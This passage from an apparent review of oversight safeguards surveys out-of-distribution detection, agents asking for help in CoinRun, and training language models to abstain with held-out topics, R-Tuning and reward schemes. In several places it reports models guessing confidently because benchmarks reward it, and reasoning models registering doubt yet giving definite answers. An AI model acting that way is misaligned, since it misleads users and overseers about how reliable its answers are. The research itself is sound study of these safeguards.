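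Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions of variation most useful for detecting a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer would need to know what kind of unfamiliar question is coming to choose which directions to keep.

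The choice of distance also affects whether nearby questions deserve similar answers. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size would treat two very different cases as near neighbours. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors measure similarity in a way that avoids this problem.

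### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several models on the same checked inputs, each starting from different random settings, and abstain when they disagree. Training pushes them towards the same answers on the checked inputs but not necessarily elsewhere.

Disagreement can separate unfamiliar questions from hard ones, which a single model's confidence can't do. Imagine ten models choosing between two plans. If every model gives each plan a 50% chance, the average is 50–50 and the models agree that the choice is close. If five are certain of one plan and five are certain of the other, the average is also 50–50, but now the models have learned different rules. The standard formula for separating these cases uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for a certainty:

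entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. It comes entirely from the individual models' uncertainty in the first case, and entirely from disagreement between the models in the second.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement between models shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even on unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data on buses and trams, the models could agree about everything, including cable cars. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues estimated uncertainty over the final layer of a network, and this estimate became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added training data.

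The objection is weaker for more flexible models. That experiment varied only one linear layer, which enough data can determine completely. If two possible rules agree on every bus and tram but differ on cable cars, no amount of data on buses and trams is enough to tell which is correct. An ordinary ensemble may still miss the difference, because it contains only a few of the possible rules and its members may all have learned the same one. Methods with proofs, such as Rejectron, instead search for a rule that disagrees.

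### The highest output probability

The probability the model assigns to its top answer is the signal that needs the least extra computation, since the model calculates it anyway. It remains competitive with more elaborate detectors on image benchmarks.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's outputs still produces high error rates. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, scores based on the classifiers' outputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The scores also wrongly flagged many familiar images. Uncertainty about the label is justified when a photograph contains objects from several categories, and the AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 60%.

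They ran a similar test on BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of those pairs, it also accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI, which is about as good as accepting 95% of all inputs at random. The SNLI result may be harmless, since SNLI has the same task and labels and BART may have answered many of its examples correctly. The QNLI result is more worrying because QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which BART's labels don't fit.

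Low confidence is better at predicting errors. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the instructions. They checked whether each model's top probability was calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. They also checked whether the top probability was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that always gives 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its probabilities separate the two perfectly.

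The chat models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But their probabilities did predict which answers were right, generally better in more accurate models. In the table below, the AUROC is the chance that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC for predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
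| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

The pattern is loose, since SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate but differed by 16 points in AUROC. All these models are several generations old. In a summary of the later published version, which covers 15 models, Plaut reports that models are well calibrated before they are fine-tuned for chat, and concludes that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

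That information was enough to make abstaining worthwhile. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one or minus two for a wrong answer. If a model's stated probability of being right were accurate, the model should answer when that probability is above 50% under the milder penalty and above 67% under the harsher one. The stated probabilities were too high for those cut-offs, so the researchers chose a threshold using 20 labelled questions. Abstaining below that threshold improved scores substantially under both penalties.

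These results support using confidence to catch hard questions, but they show little about unfamiliar ones, because the experiment didn't separate questions that resembled the models' training data from those that didn't.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal features to predict something, such as whether a question is unfamiliar to the model. It doesn't rely on the model's stated confidence, so it could help if that confidence doesn't reflect what the model detects.

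A probe for unfamiliarity needs labelled examples of unfamiliar questions, which the developer has to supply. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is in effect a probe with ideal examples. Real probes would have to be trained on whatever substitutes the developer thought of.

A detector trained on substitutes for unfamiliar inputs may not recognize the unfamiliar inputs it later meets. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards, porcupines, and a third category, "other", illustrated with cups and skyscrapers. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment trained the whole network rather than a probe on an already trained one, but a probe whose unfamiliar examples were cable cars and ferries could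 fail in the same way on a proposal to close a bus route and pay for taxis.

Features may also leave out the very thing that has changed, as experiments with a video-game agent showed.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, ran to the wall even when the coin was elsewhere. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could recognise the change and ask for help.

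Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the expert. The first agent then played 1,000 such levels. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and every other outcome earned nothing. At each time step the agent could act alone or ask for help, in which case the expert chose that step's action. Because the burden of providing help varies so much between applications, they didn't deduct points for it and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

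Five methods triggered a request for help when the agent's action probabilities suggested uncertainty, for example when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. Two others used Deep SVDD, a neural network trained to map normal inputs into a small sphere and flag any that land outside it. One took the game image as input, and the other the agent's internal features. All thresholds came from scores on training levels.

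Every method did better than never asking, but the five based on action probabilities mostly asked once the agent had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the misplaced coin. Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did much better than those five and about as well as Deep SVDD.

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies for requesting help directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do. Both far outperformed every realistic method. The policy given the game image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay and the expert could guide the jump.

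Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. During training, the coin's position never changed what the agent should do, so the agent didn't need to represent it. If they are right, no method that relies only on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

#### The 2026 version

Czempin and colleagues returned to CoinRun in 2026, in work that Plaut supervised and has summarised. This time, once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. This better fits high-stakes uses, where handing control back to an unsure agent would be risky.

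Average return was plotted against how often the agent asked for help. The simplest baseline decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand it to the expert, which produces a straight line. If the agent alone averaged 8.2 points and the expert 9.6, handing over half the levels would average 8.9. A method is only useful if its curve lies above this line, meaning it asks in the levels where help makes the most difference. Returns in the experiment ran from roughly 8.2 to 9.6, so the agent collected most of the coins even without help, presumably because many lay in its path.

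Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its highest action probability was below a threshold. In the other, it asked with a fixed small probability at every time step. An ensemble and both versions of Deep SVDD did not beat the straight line. Plaut suggests a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to detect.

In the second method, the agent asks for help at random, regardless of what is happening in the game. With a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has a 39% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 95% chance by step 300. Levels in which it finds the coin end early, so most requests come in levels where it is stuck at the wall. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

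The two studies seem to conflict, since asking when the highest action probability is low did worse than random asking in 2024 but better in 2026. However, random asking with a fresh choice at every step did well both times, as the random method in 2024 and as one of the two best methods in 2026. The change in control may explain the remaining difference. When the expert keeps control, it can go back for the coin even if the agent has already reached the wall, so a late request is more useful.

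More varied training would have avoided the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A developer who knows that the coin's position matters can easily vary it in training, but detectors are meant for changes that nobody thought to include.

#### Other games and robots

CoinRun is one game with one kind of change. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods of asking for help in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They scored each method across a range of penalties for asking. No method came first in more than three environments. In several, asking at random with a tuned probability beat more sophisticated methods. Methods based on the agent's output probabilities clearly outperformed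 Deep SVDD in ten environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies directly on the test environments to choose when to ask. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's internal features or outputs. This fits the CoinRun result and suggests giving a detector the question itself as well as the distilled model's representation of it.

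Danesh and colleagues also tried choosing thresholds without access to the new situations. A deliberately undertrained agent served as the novice on the training tasks, and the fully trained agent served as the expert. In most environments, thresholds chosen this way performed almost as well as thresholds chosen on the real test. But the method requires a rough estimate of how badly the agent will do in the new setting, and they excluded environments where they couldn't build a suitable novice. In amplification, the distilled model from an earlier round could serve as the novice and the current one as the expert.

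### What no detector can do

Better engineering may fix some of these failures, but Zhang and colleagues proved that no score works against every kind of novelty. A score reduces a question to one number, so many different questions share the same number. A new source of questions can therefore differ from the old one and still produce exactly the same distribution of scores, in which case the detector flags new questions at the same rate as familiar ones.

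Some of the novelty that this proof covers is harmless. If the checked inputs are spread evenly over ten cities and all get the same score, the detector can't recognise a new source that asks only about the tenth city. That hardly matters, because the overseer has checked questions about that city. But if the score also doesn't depend on whether a plan demolishes homes, the detector would miss a new source in which every plan demolishes homes, even if no checked plan did.

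Zhang and colleagues conclude that a developer must specify which kinds of novelty matter. They also point out that the detector has to judge each input alone, without a batch of inputs like the one Rejectron relies on.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar examples alone. A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), notes that some of the conditions behind these theorems may not hold in practice.

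*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended one of these negative results and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. It showed that detection can be impossible to learn however many familiar examples the algorithm gets, even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and no single detector works for all of them.

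Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is possible under some conditions. The simplest is that every unfamiliar input is guaranteed to lie more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts a question only if it lies within τ of a checked input will then never accept an unfamiliar question, and its false refusals become rarer as the record of checked inputs grows. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples the detector needs.

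Covering the familiar region can take an enormous number of examples. If the region is about ten times as wide as the gap, it takes roughly ten examples in one dimension, a hundred in two and 10²⁰ in twenty. Real questions may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have features, but the developer would need a reason to think so. The guarantee also depends on a distance that puts every unfamiliar question beyond the gap. A learned distance can fail to do that, as it did with the dogs that looked like cats.

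Li and colleagues' criticism of confidence also applies to feature distance, because neither directly estimates the probability that the input came from a different source. Combining the two helped only on some datasets, since both fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features.

Li and colleagues' criticism is sound, but the question they propose instead isn't quite the right one for the safeguard either. They say that for mild changes, such as noisy images, developers may prefer a model that generalises well over one that raises an alarm. With a distilled model, rewording a question could make it look new even though the overseer's record was still good evidence about the answer. The record could also become almost useless because of a single added clause about demolishing homes, while the question still looked ordinary.

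### Known from pretraining but never checked

Most experiments so far used models trained mainly on one task, so the training data roughly defined what was familiar to them. A modern language model is pretrained on an enormous amount of text, then post-trained on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Distillation from an amplified overseer would probably happen during post-training. As Plaut notes, a situation can be unfamiliar relative to post-training but familiar relative to pretraining.

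The cable-car question is probably like this. The model may have learned from thousands of pages how much cable cars cost and when high winds close them. But if the overseer checked only answers about buses and trams, the model has no checked example of how to weigh these facts, or of whether cabins passing over people's gardens should count against a route.

The signals would probably respond to such a question differently. The table gives expectations, not measurements.

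| Signal | Likely response to a well-known but unchecked question |
|---|---|
| Likelihood under the pretrained model | High, because similar text is common |
| Likelihood under a model trained only on checked questions | Low, if that model learned their subjects and not just their style |
| Distance from the checked inputs | Large, if the features separate cable cars from trams and other differences don't drown this out |
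| Disagreement between copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model | Low, because the copies share the same background |
| Highest output probability | High, if pretraining supplies a ready answer |

Pretraining can help with distance, because a model that has learned about both cats and dogs is more likely to have features that separate them. Li and colleagues found that larger models with broader pretraining generally detected unfamiliar images better, but improvement was slow on difficult cases. Even for the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier given the right labels fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC. Existing detectors did worse, largely because they couldn't identify which features mattered.

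A developer could also use a likelihood ratio, dividing a question's probability under a model of the checked questions by its probability under a model of general text. A cable-car question would then have a low ratio because it is ordinary on the web but rare in the overseer's record. Zhang and colleagues note that such ratio tests are the best possible when the developer has correctly specified the alternative source, but that they lose power against other sources. The ratio would be less useful for questions that are rare in both the record and general text.

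Plaut points out that pretraining data is vast and usually unpublished, which makes it hard for outside researchers to say what is unfamiliar to a language model. But the developer of a distilled model has the overseer's entire record, which is much smaller, so a detector can compare each new question directly with the checked inputs.

Repeated rounds of amplification create a smaller version of the same gap. If each distilled model starts from the previous one, the fifth-round model may have an answer that it learned in the second round from a much weaker overseer and that the fifth-round overseer never reviewed. The question would look familiar to the model for the same reason that cable cars do. To catch such questions, the detector has to measure distance from the current overseer's record only.

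## Training the distilled model to refuse

A detector only produces a score. A separate filter could turn that score into a refusal, but the proposed safeguard trains the distilled model itself to write "I don't know" instead of an answer.

Training the model to refuse unfamiliar questions is circular, because the training examples make those questions familiar. To teach it to refuse questions about cable cars, a developer would have to add some to the record with the label "I don't know". The model would then refuse them because it was trained on those labels, just as it recommends trams on busy routes because it was trained on examples of that answer. We still wouldn't know whether it would refuse a question about something still unfamiliar, such as driverless taxis.

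Developers cannot write training examples of questions they have not anticipated. Instead, they train the model to refuse substitute questions that they treat as unfamiliar, and rely on this behavior generalizing to questions that actually are. The main methods differ in where the substitute questions come from.

Chat models also refuse requests that their developers consider harmful, such as requests for instructions on making a weapon. This is a separate behaviour because it depends on what someone could do with the answer, not on whether the model can give one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, and the figures below include only refusals for lack of knowledge or missing information. A model could be good at one kind of refusal and bad at the other, so a combined refusal rate is not very informative.

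### Topics held out on purpose

The simplest stand-in is a topic that the developer withholds from the overseer. In the transit example, the overseer answers questions about buses and trams. The developer also collects questions about ferries, airports and school budgets, labels every one "I don't know", and trains the model on both sets. The second set takes none of the overseer's time, because the label is always the same.

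Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested a version of this on classifiers. Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = (ordinary loss on familiar inputs) + λ × (loss on stand-ins)

The second term pushes the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when it sees a stand-in. With ten labels, the ideal output is 10% for each, so a low top probability suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The number λ sets how much the stand-ins count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

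They then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier absent from training. The table shows how many familiar inputs a threshold would wrongly flag if it were strict enough to catch most of the outliers.

| Familiar inputs | Stand-ins | Outliers caught | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | Varied web images | 95% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
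| Photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | Varied web images | 95% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Messages from online discussion groups | Wikipedia sentences | 90% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 90% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

Training a model to refuse some unfamiliar inputs can teach it to refuse others, sometimes very different ones. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as examples of unfamiliar inputs became better at flagging emojis as unfamiliar.

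The choice of stand-ins mattered a great deal. When Hendrycks and colleagues made stand-ins by adding noise to familiar images, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new outliers. More varied stand-ins improved detection. A CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5% on one standard measure of detection with ten categories of stand-in and 85.1% with thirty, but adding categories beyond fifty brought almost no further gain.

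Stand-ins also need to resemble the familiar data in features that have nothing to do with whether a question is familiar. On text, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the stand-ins to look more like the familiar examples. Otherwise the network could use an easy cue to tell the two apart and learn nothing more general. Suppose the city's bus and tram questions all come on the planning office's standard form, and the developer takes the ferry questions from the web. The model could learn to refuse only questions that aren't on the form, and it would then answer a cable-car question that came on the form.

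They also tried giving classifiers an extra "reject" label, the closest thing in the paper to training a model to say "I don't know". Stand-ins improved this method too, but it still performed less well than a classifier that spreads its probability evenly. A developer may therefore do better by training the model to produce a useful score and then applying a threshold than by training it to refuse.

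It is unclear how well this carries over to a language model that has already read about ferries. The model could fit the transit training data equally well by refusing questions about ferries, airports and school budgets, or by refusing questions about everything except buses and trams. Only the second rule would lead it to refuse questions about cable cars. Using a long and varied list of held-out topics should favour the second rule, because the list becomes harder to learn than the exception for buses and trams. The developer can check this by leaving a few held-out topics out of the refusal training too, then seeing whether the model refuses questions about them. This is a fair test, although it covers only topics the developer thought of.

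### What copying the overseer teaches

Distillation by itself tends to teach a model to guess rather than refuse. Suppose the amplified overseer spends an afternoon estimating the cost of a tram tunnel, splits the question into forty parts, and answers £340 million. The distilled model is trained only on the question and the figure. If it can't work out the cost in one step, it can still reduce its training loss by learning that answers to tunnel questions are usually firm numbers in the hundreds of millions. The overseer had good grounds for its figure, but the model learns to give equally firm figures when it is guessing.

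Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when fine-tuning examples require knowledge the pretrained model lacks, the model can't learn the right answer to each one, so it learns a single "blind guess" that does as well as possible across all of them. The model would then give this guess whenever a new question is beyond its knowledge.

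They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, by changing only the labels on the examples it didn't know. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the right answers to those examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. On new questions the model didn't know, the model from the first experiment spread its probability over all four letters, and the model from the second split it between B and C.

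They also fine-tuned three versions on trivia questions:

| Labels on the training questions | What the model did as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer for every question | Gave more and more wrong answers |
| The true answer where the model knew it, "I don't know" where it didn't | Said "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | Said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not it knew |

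The third version matters most for amplification. It was trained on as many refusals as the second but learned nothing useful from them, because they weren't paired with the questions it couldn't answer. The overseer's "?" outputs have a similar weakness, since they mark questions the overseer couldn't resolve rather than questions the model can't answer.

Kang and colleagues defined unfamiliar questions by what the pretrained model knew, and drew their test questions from the same source as the fine-tuning questions. Their results therefore explain how a model behaves when it lacks knowledge, but don't cover questions that the model can answer from pretraining but the overseer never checked.

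#### A judge with the same problem

The overseer is too slow to judge every attempt, so a developer may train the distilled model against a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. The reward model can also lack the knowledge to check an answer, and Kang and colleagues found that the score it gives then depends on its training examples too. If the answers it couldn't verify in training were all correct, it learned to give high scores to anything it couldn't verify.

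They compared two reward models on the task of writing short biographies and plot summaries. Both started from Llama 2 7B, and an automatic fact-checker scored their training examples, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. The "standard" reward model trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. The "conservative" one trained on answers written by Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's claims about unfamiliar topics are mostly false, so this reward model learned to usually give unverifiable claims low scores.

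| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative version made far fewer false claims without making fewer true ones. On obscure subjects it simply wrote less.

GPT-3.5 plays roughly the role of the amplified overseer here, since it supplies good answers that the learner can't check. A reward model trained only on the overseer's own answers would probably overrate confident claims in the same way. The experiment suggests having the overseer grade the distilled model's attempts as well. This takes overseer time but produces examples of plausible but wrong claims.

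### Labels from the model's own mistakes

If the refusals have to be attached to the questions that the model can't answer, the developer first has to find out which ones those are. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this by testing the model before training it. Applied to distillation, their recipe would go as follows:

1. Ask the model every question in the overseer's record, before any fine-tuning on that record.
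2. Compare its answers with the overseer's.
3. Add "I am sure" after the overseer's answer where the model agreed, and "I am unsure" where it didn't.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

In use, the model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure. An answer marked "unsure" counts as a refusal. Because each training example keeps the correct answer, the model can still learn from questions it got wrong. In a variant that needs no correct answers, the developer asks the model each question ten times and marks the half with the most varied answers as "unsure".

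On questions with false premises, LLaMA-13B refused 96% of the time after R-Tuning, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also trained models on half the subjects in two question sets, tested them on the other half, and scored how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons. The largest improvement was with LLaMA-13B, which scored 77.3% with R-Tuning and 64.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the same questions, LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning, at 74.6% compared with 78.1%. These models are old, but the mixed results are a reason not to assume that learning to refuse on some subjects will transfer to others.

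This recipe uses questions that the overseer has checked and the model got wrong as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. They teach the model to recognise gaps in its own knowledge, but not which questions fall outside the overseer's record. A cable-car question outside that record would still resemble the examples labelled "I am sure" if the model found it easy. Held-out topics help the model recognise questions outside the record, but not gaps in its own knowledge, so a developer would probably want to use both.

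The labels also go out of date, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer and each round of amplification produces a new model. To redo them, the developer only has to run the new model on the same questions, since the overseer's answers are already in the record.

### Scoring a refusal between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of fixed labels. The model tries to answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well, so the scores determine when refusing is worthwhile.

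Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple rule for setting them. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

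So answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The preprint mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests how open models respond to stated scoring rules, uses 3.) This is Chow's rule in different units, with a refusal penalty of 1 − t.

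Plain accuracy is the special case where t is zero. A wrong answer then loses no points, the average score for answering is p, and even a model with a 5% chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks score answers this way, with no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still make things up after post-training in large part because developers optimise for these benchmarks.

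Some newer evaluations do penalise errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. It doesn't disclose the penalty to the products, so it measures how cautious they are by default. Kalai and colleagues would prefer to state the threshold in the question. A single model could then do well at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty favours models whose default caution happens to match it. Stating the threshold would suit a distilled model, because the city could require 95% confidence for a question about bridge safety and 60% for one about bus-stop seating.

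Like Chow's rule, this scoring rule needs a good estimate of p, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the incentive alone doesn't ensure that the model has one. The developer can also apply the scores only to questions with an answer to compare against, which in amplification means questions the overseer has already checked.

#### Results with three scores

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Kalai and colleagues' rule, a model scored this way should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

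The training method samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If eight attempts include two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average is −3/8, so "I don't know" is better than average and becomes more likely. With five right and two wrong, the average is +3/8 and "I don't know" becomes less likely. Training therefore encourages or discourages refusal on each question according to how well the current model answers it. If abstaining scored −1 like a wrong answer, it would never beat the average.

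The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents. In this comparison, R-Tuning means asking each training question 256 times and using "I don't know" as the label if none of the answers was right.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47.1% |
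| Supervised, correct answers only | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.5% |

Compared with the fourth row, scoring abstention at 0 halved the number of wrong answers and lost fewer than four right answers per hundred questions. That is a very good tradeoff, though partly because the model was wrong so often to begin with.

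A score of −0.5 for abstaining makes answering worthwhile above 25% confidence, and a score of +0.5 makes it worthwhile only above 75%. Wei and colleagues trained models with both. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and only 1.1 right ones per hundred questions. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 removed another 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. They conclude that 0 is best, but they judged the models with a measure that gives 0 for abstaining. A developer more worried about errors could reasonably choose +0.5.

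#### A test on a different subject

Wei and colleagues also took models trained on CRAG's factual questions and gave them GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Supervised, correct answers only | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstaining scored 0 | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

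The untrained model could solve most of the problems that the R-Tuned model refused. But supervised training on CRAG's correct answers had by itself cut maths accuracy to 16.3%, so many of the refusals may have been justified because the R-Tuned model could no longer solve those problems. The damage could come more from supervised training on other people's answers than from the refusal labels. Another supervised method, which trained the model on its own reasoning, kept accuracy at 79.5%.

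In the last row, the model answered more than 97% of the maths problems, though they are nothing like the questions in the refusal training. It was usually right, but only because pretraining had already made it good at maths. This is a success if the aim is for the model to answer whatever it can, but closer to a failure for the safeguard. Nothing in the result suggests that the model would have held back on a subject where it was fluent but its training record gave no evidence about its answers. The reward teaches the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but not when nobody has checked its answers to that kind of question.

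#### Rewarding an honest confidence

A model can also state how confident it is and leave the decision to refuse to someone else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for misplaced confidence:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
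- wrong answer: −q²

A model with a 30% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. It does best by stating its true probability of being right, p, which earns p² on average. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for accurate confidence alone would lack this second property, since it would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

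Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of them with the necessary evidence removed. After ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. With the new reward, the gap was 3 points, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% against 63.0%). On six question sets the model hadn't trained on, the gap was 40 points before any training, 46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21 with the new reward.

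A developer could raise or lower the distilled model's threshold without retraining it. The drawback is the 21-point calibration error, which could mean that answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 69% of the time. That error appeared on unfamiliar questions, which are the ones the threshold is meant to handle. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is still often high.

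### How training for right answers undoes refusal

A model can also stop refusing after it has learned to. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. One example is how much medicine to give a dog when the dose is stated in milligrams per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. Other questions rest on false premises, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. A small language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched human ones 88% of the time.

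Most of the 20 models tested did poorly, and results for the same model varied enormously between datasets. Size made almost no difference among the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on maths and science questions, where they were otherwise stronger. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve its abstention, and sometimes made it worse. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released copies from every stage of post-training. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a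 program can check, reduced abstention.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that a reasoning model had registered a problem as unsolvable even when it failed to say so. The information seems to survive the training, so a probe may be able to recover it, but the training removes the habit of acting on it. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a clear instruction to abstain in certain situations restored some of that habit.

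In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward for right answers. On maths problems with no solution, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, said "I don't know" 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which another model, o3-mini, made by deleting a necessary fact from an ordinary problem or introducing some other flaw. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the problems in it were unanswerable. On the altered problems, they rewarded the model they were training only when it said "I don't know".

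| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training | Ordinary problems only | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable maths problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solved grade-school maths problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solved problems from a 2023 maths competition | 57% | 50% |

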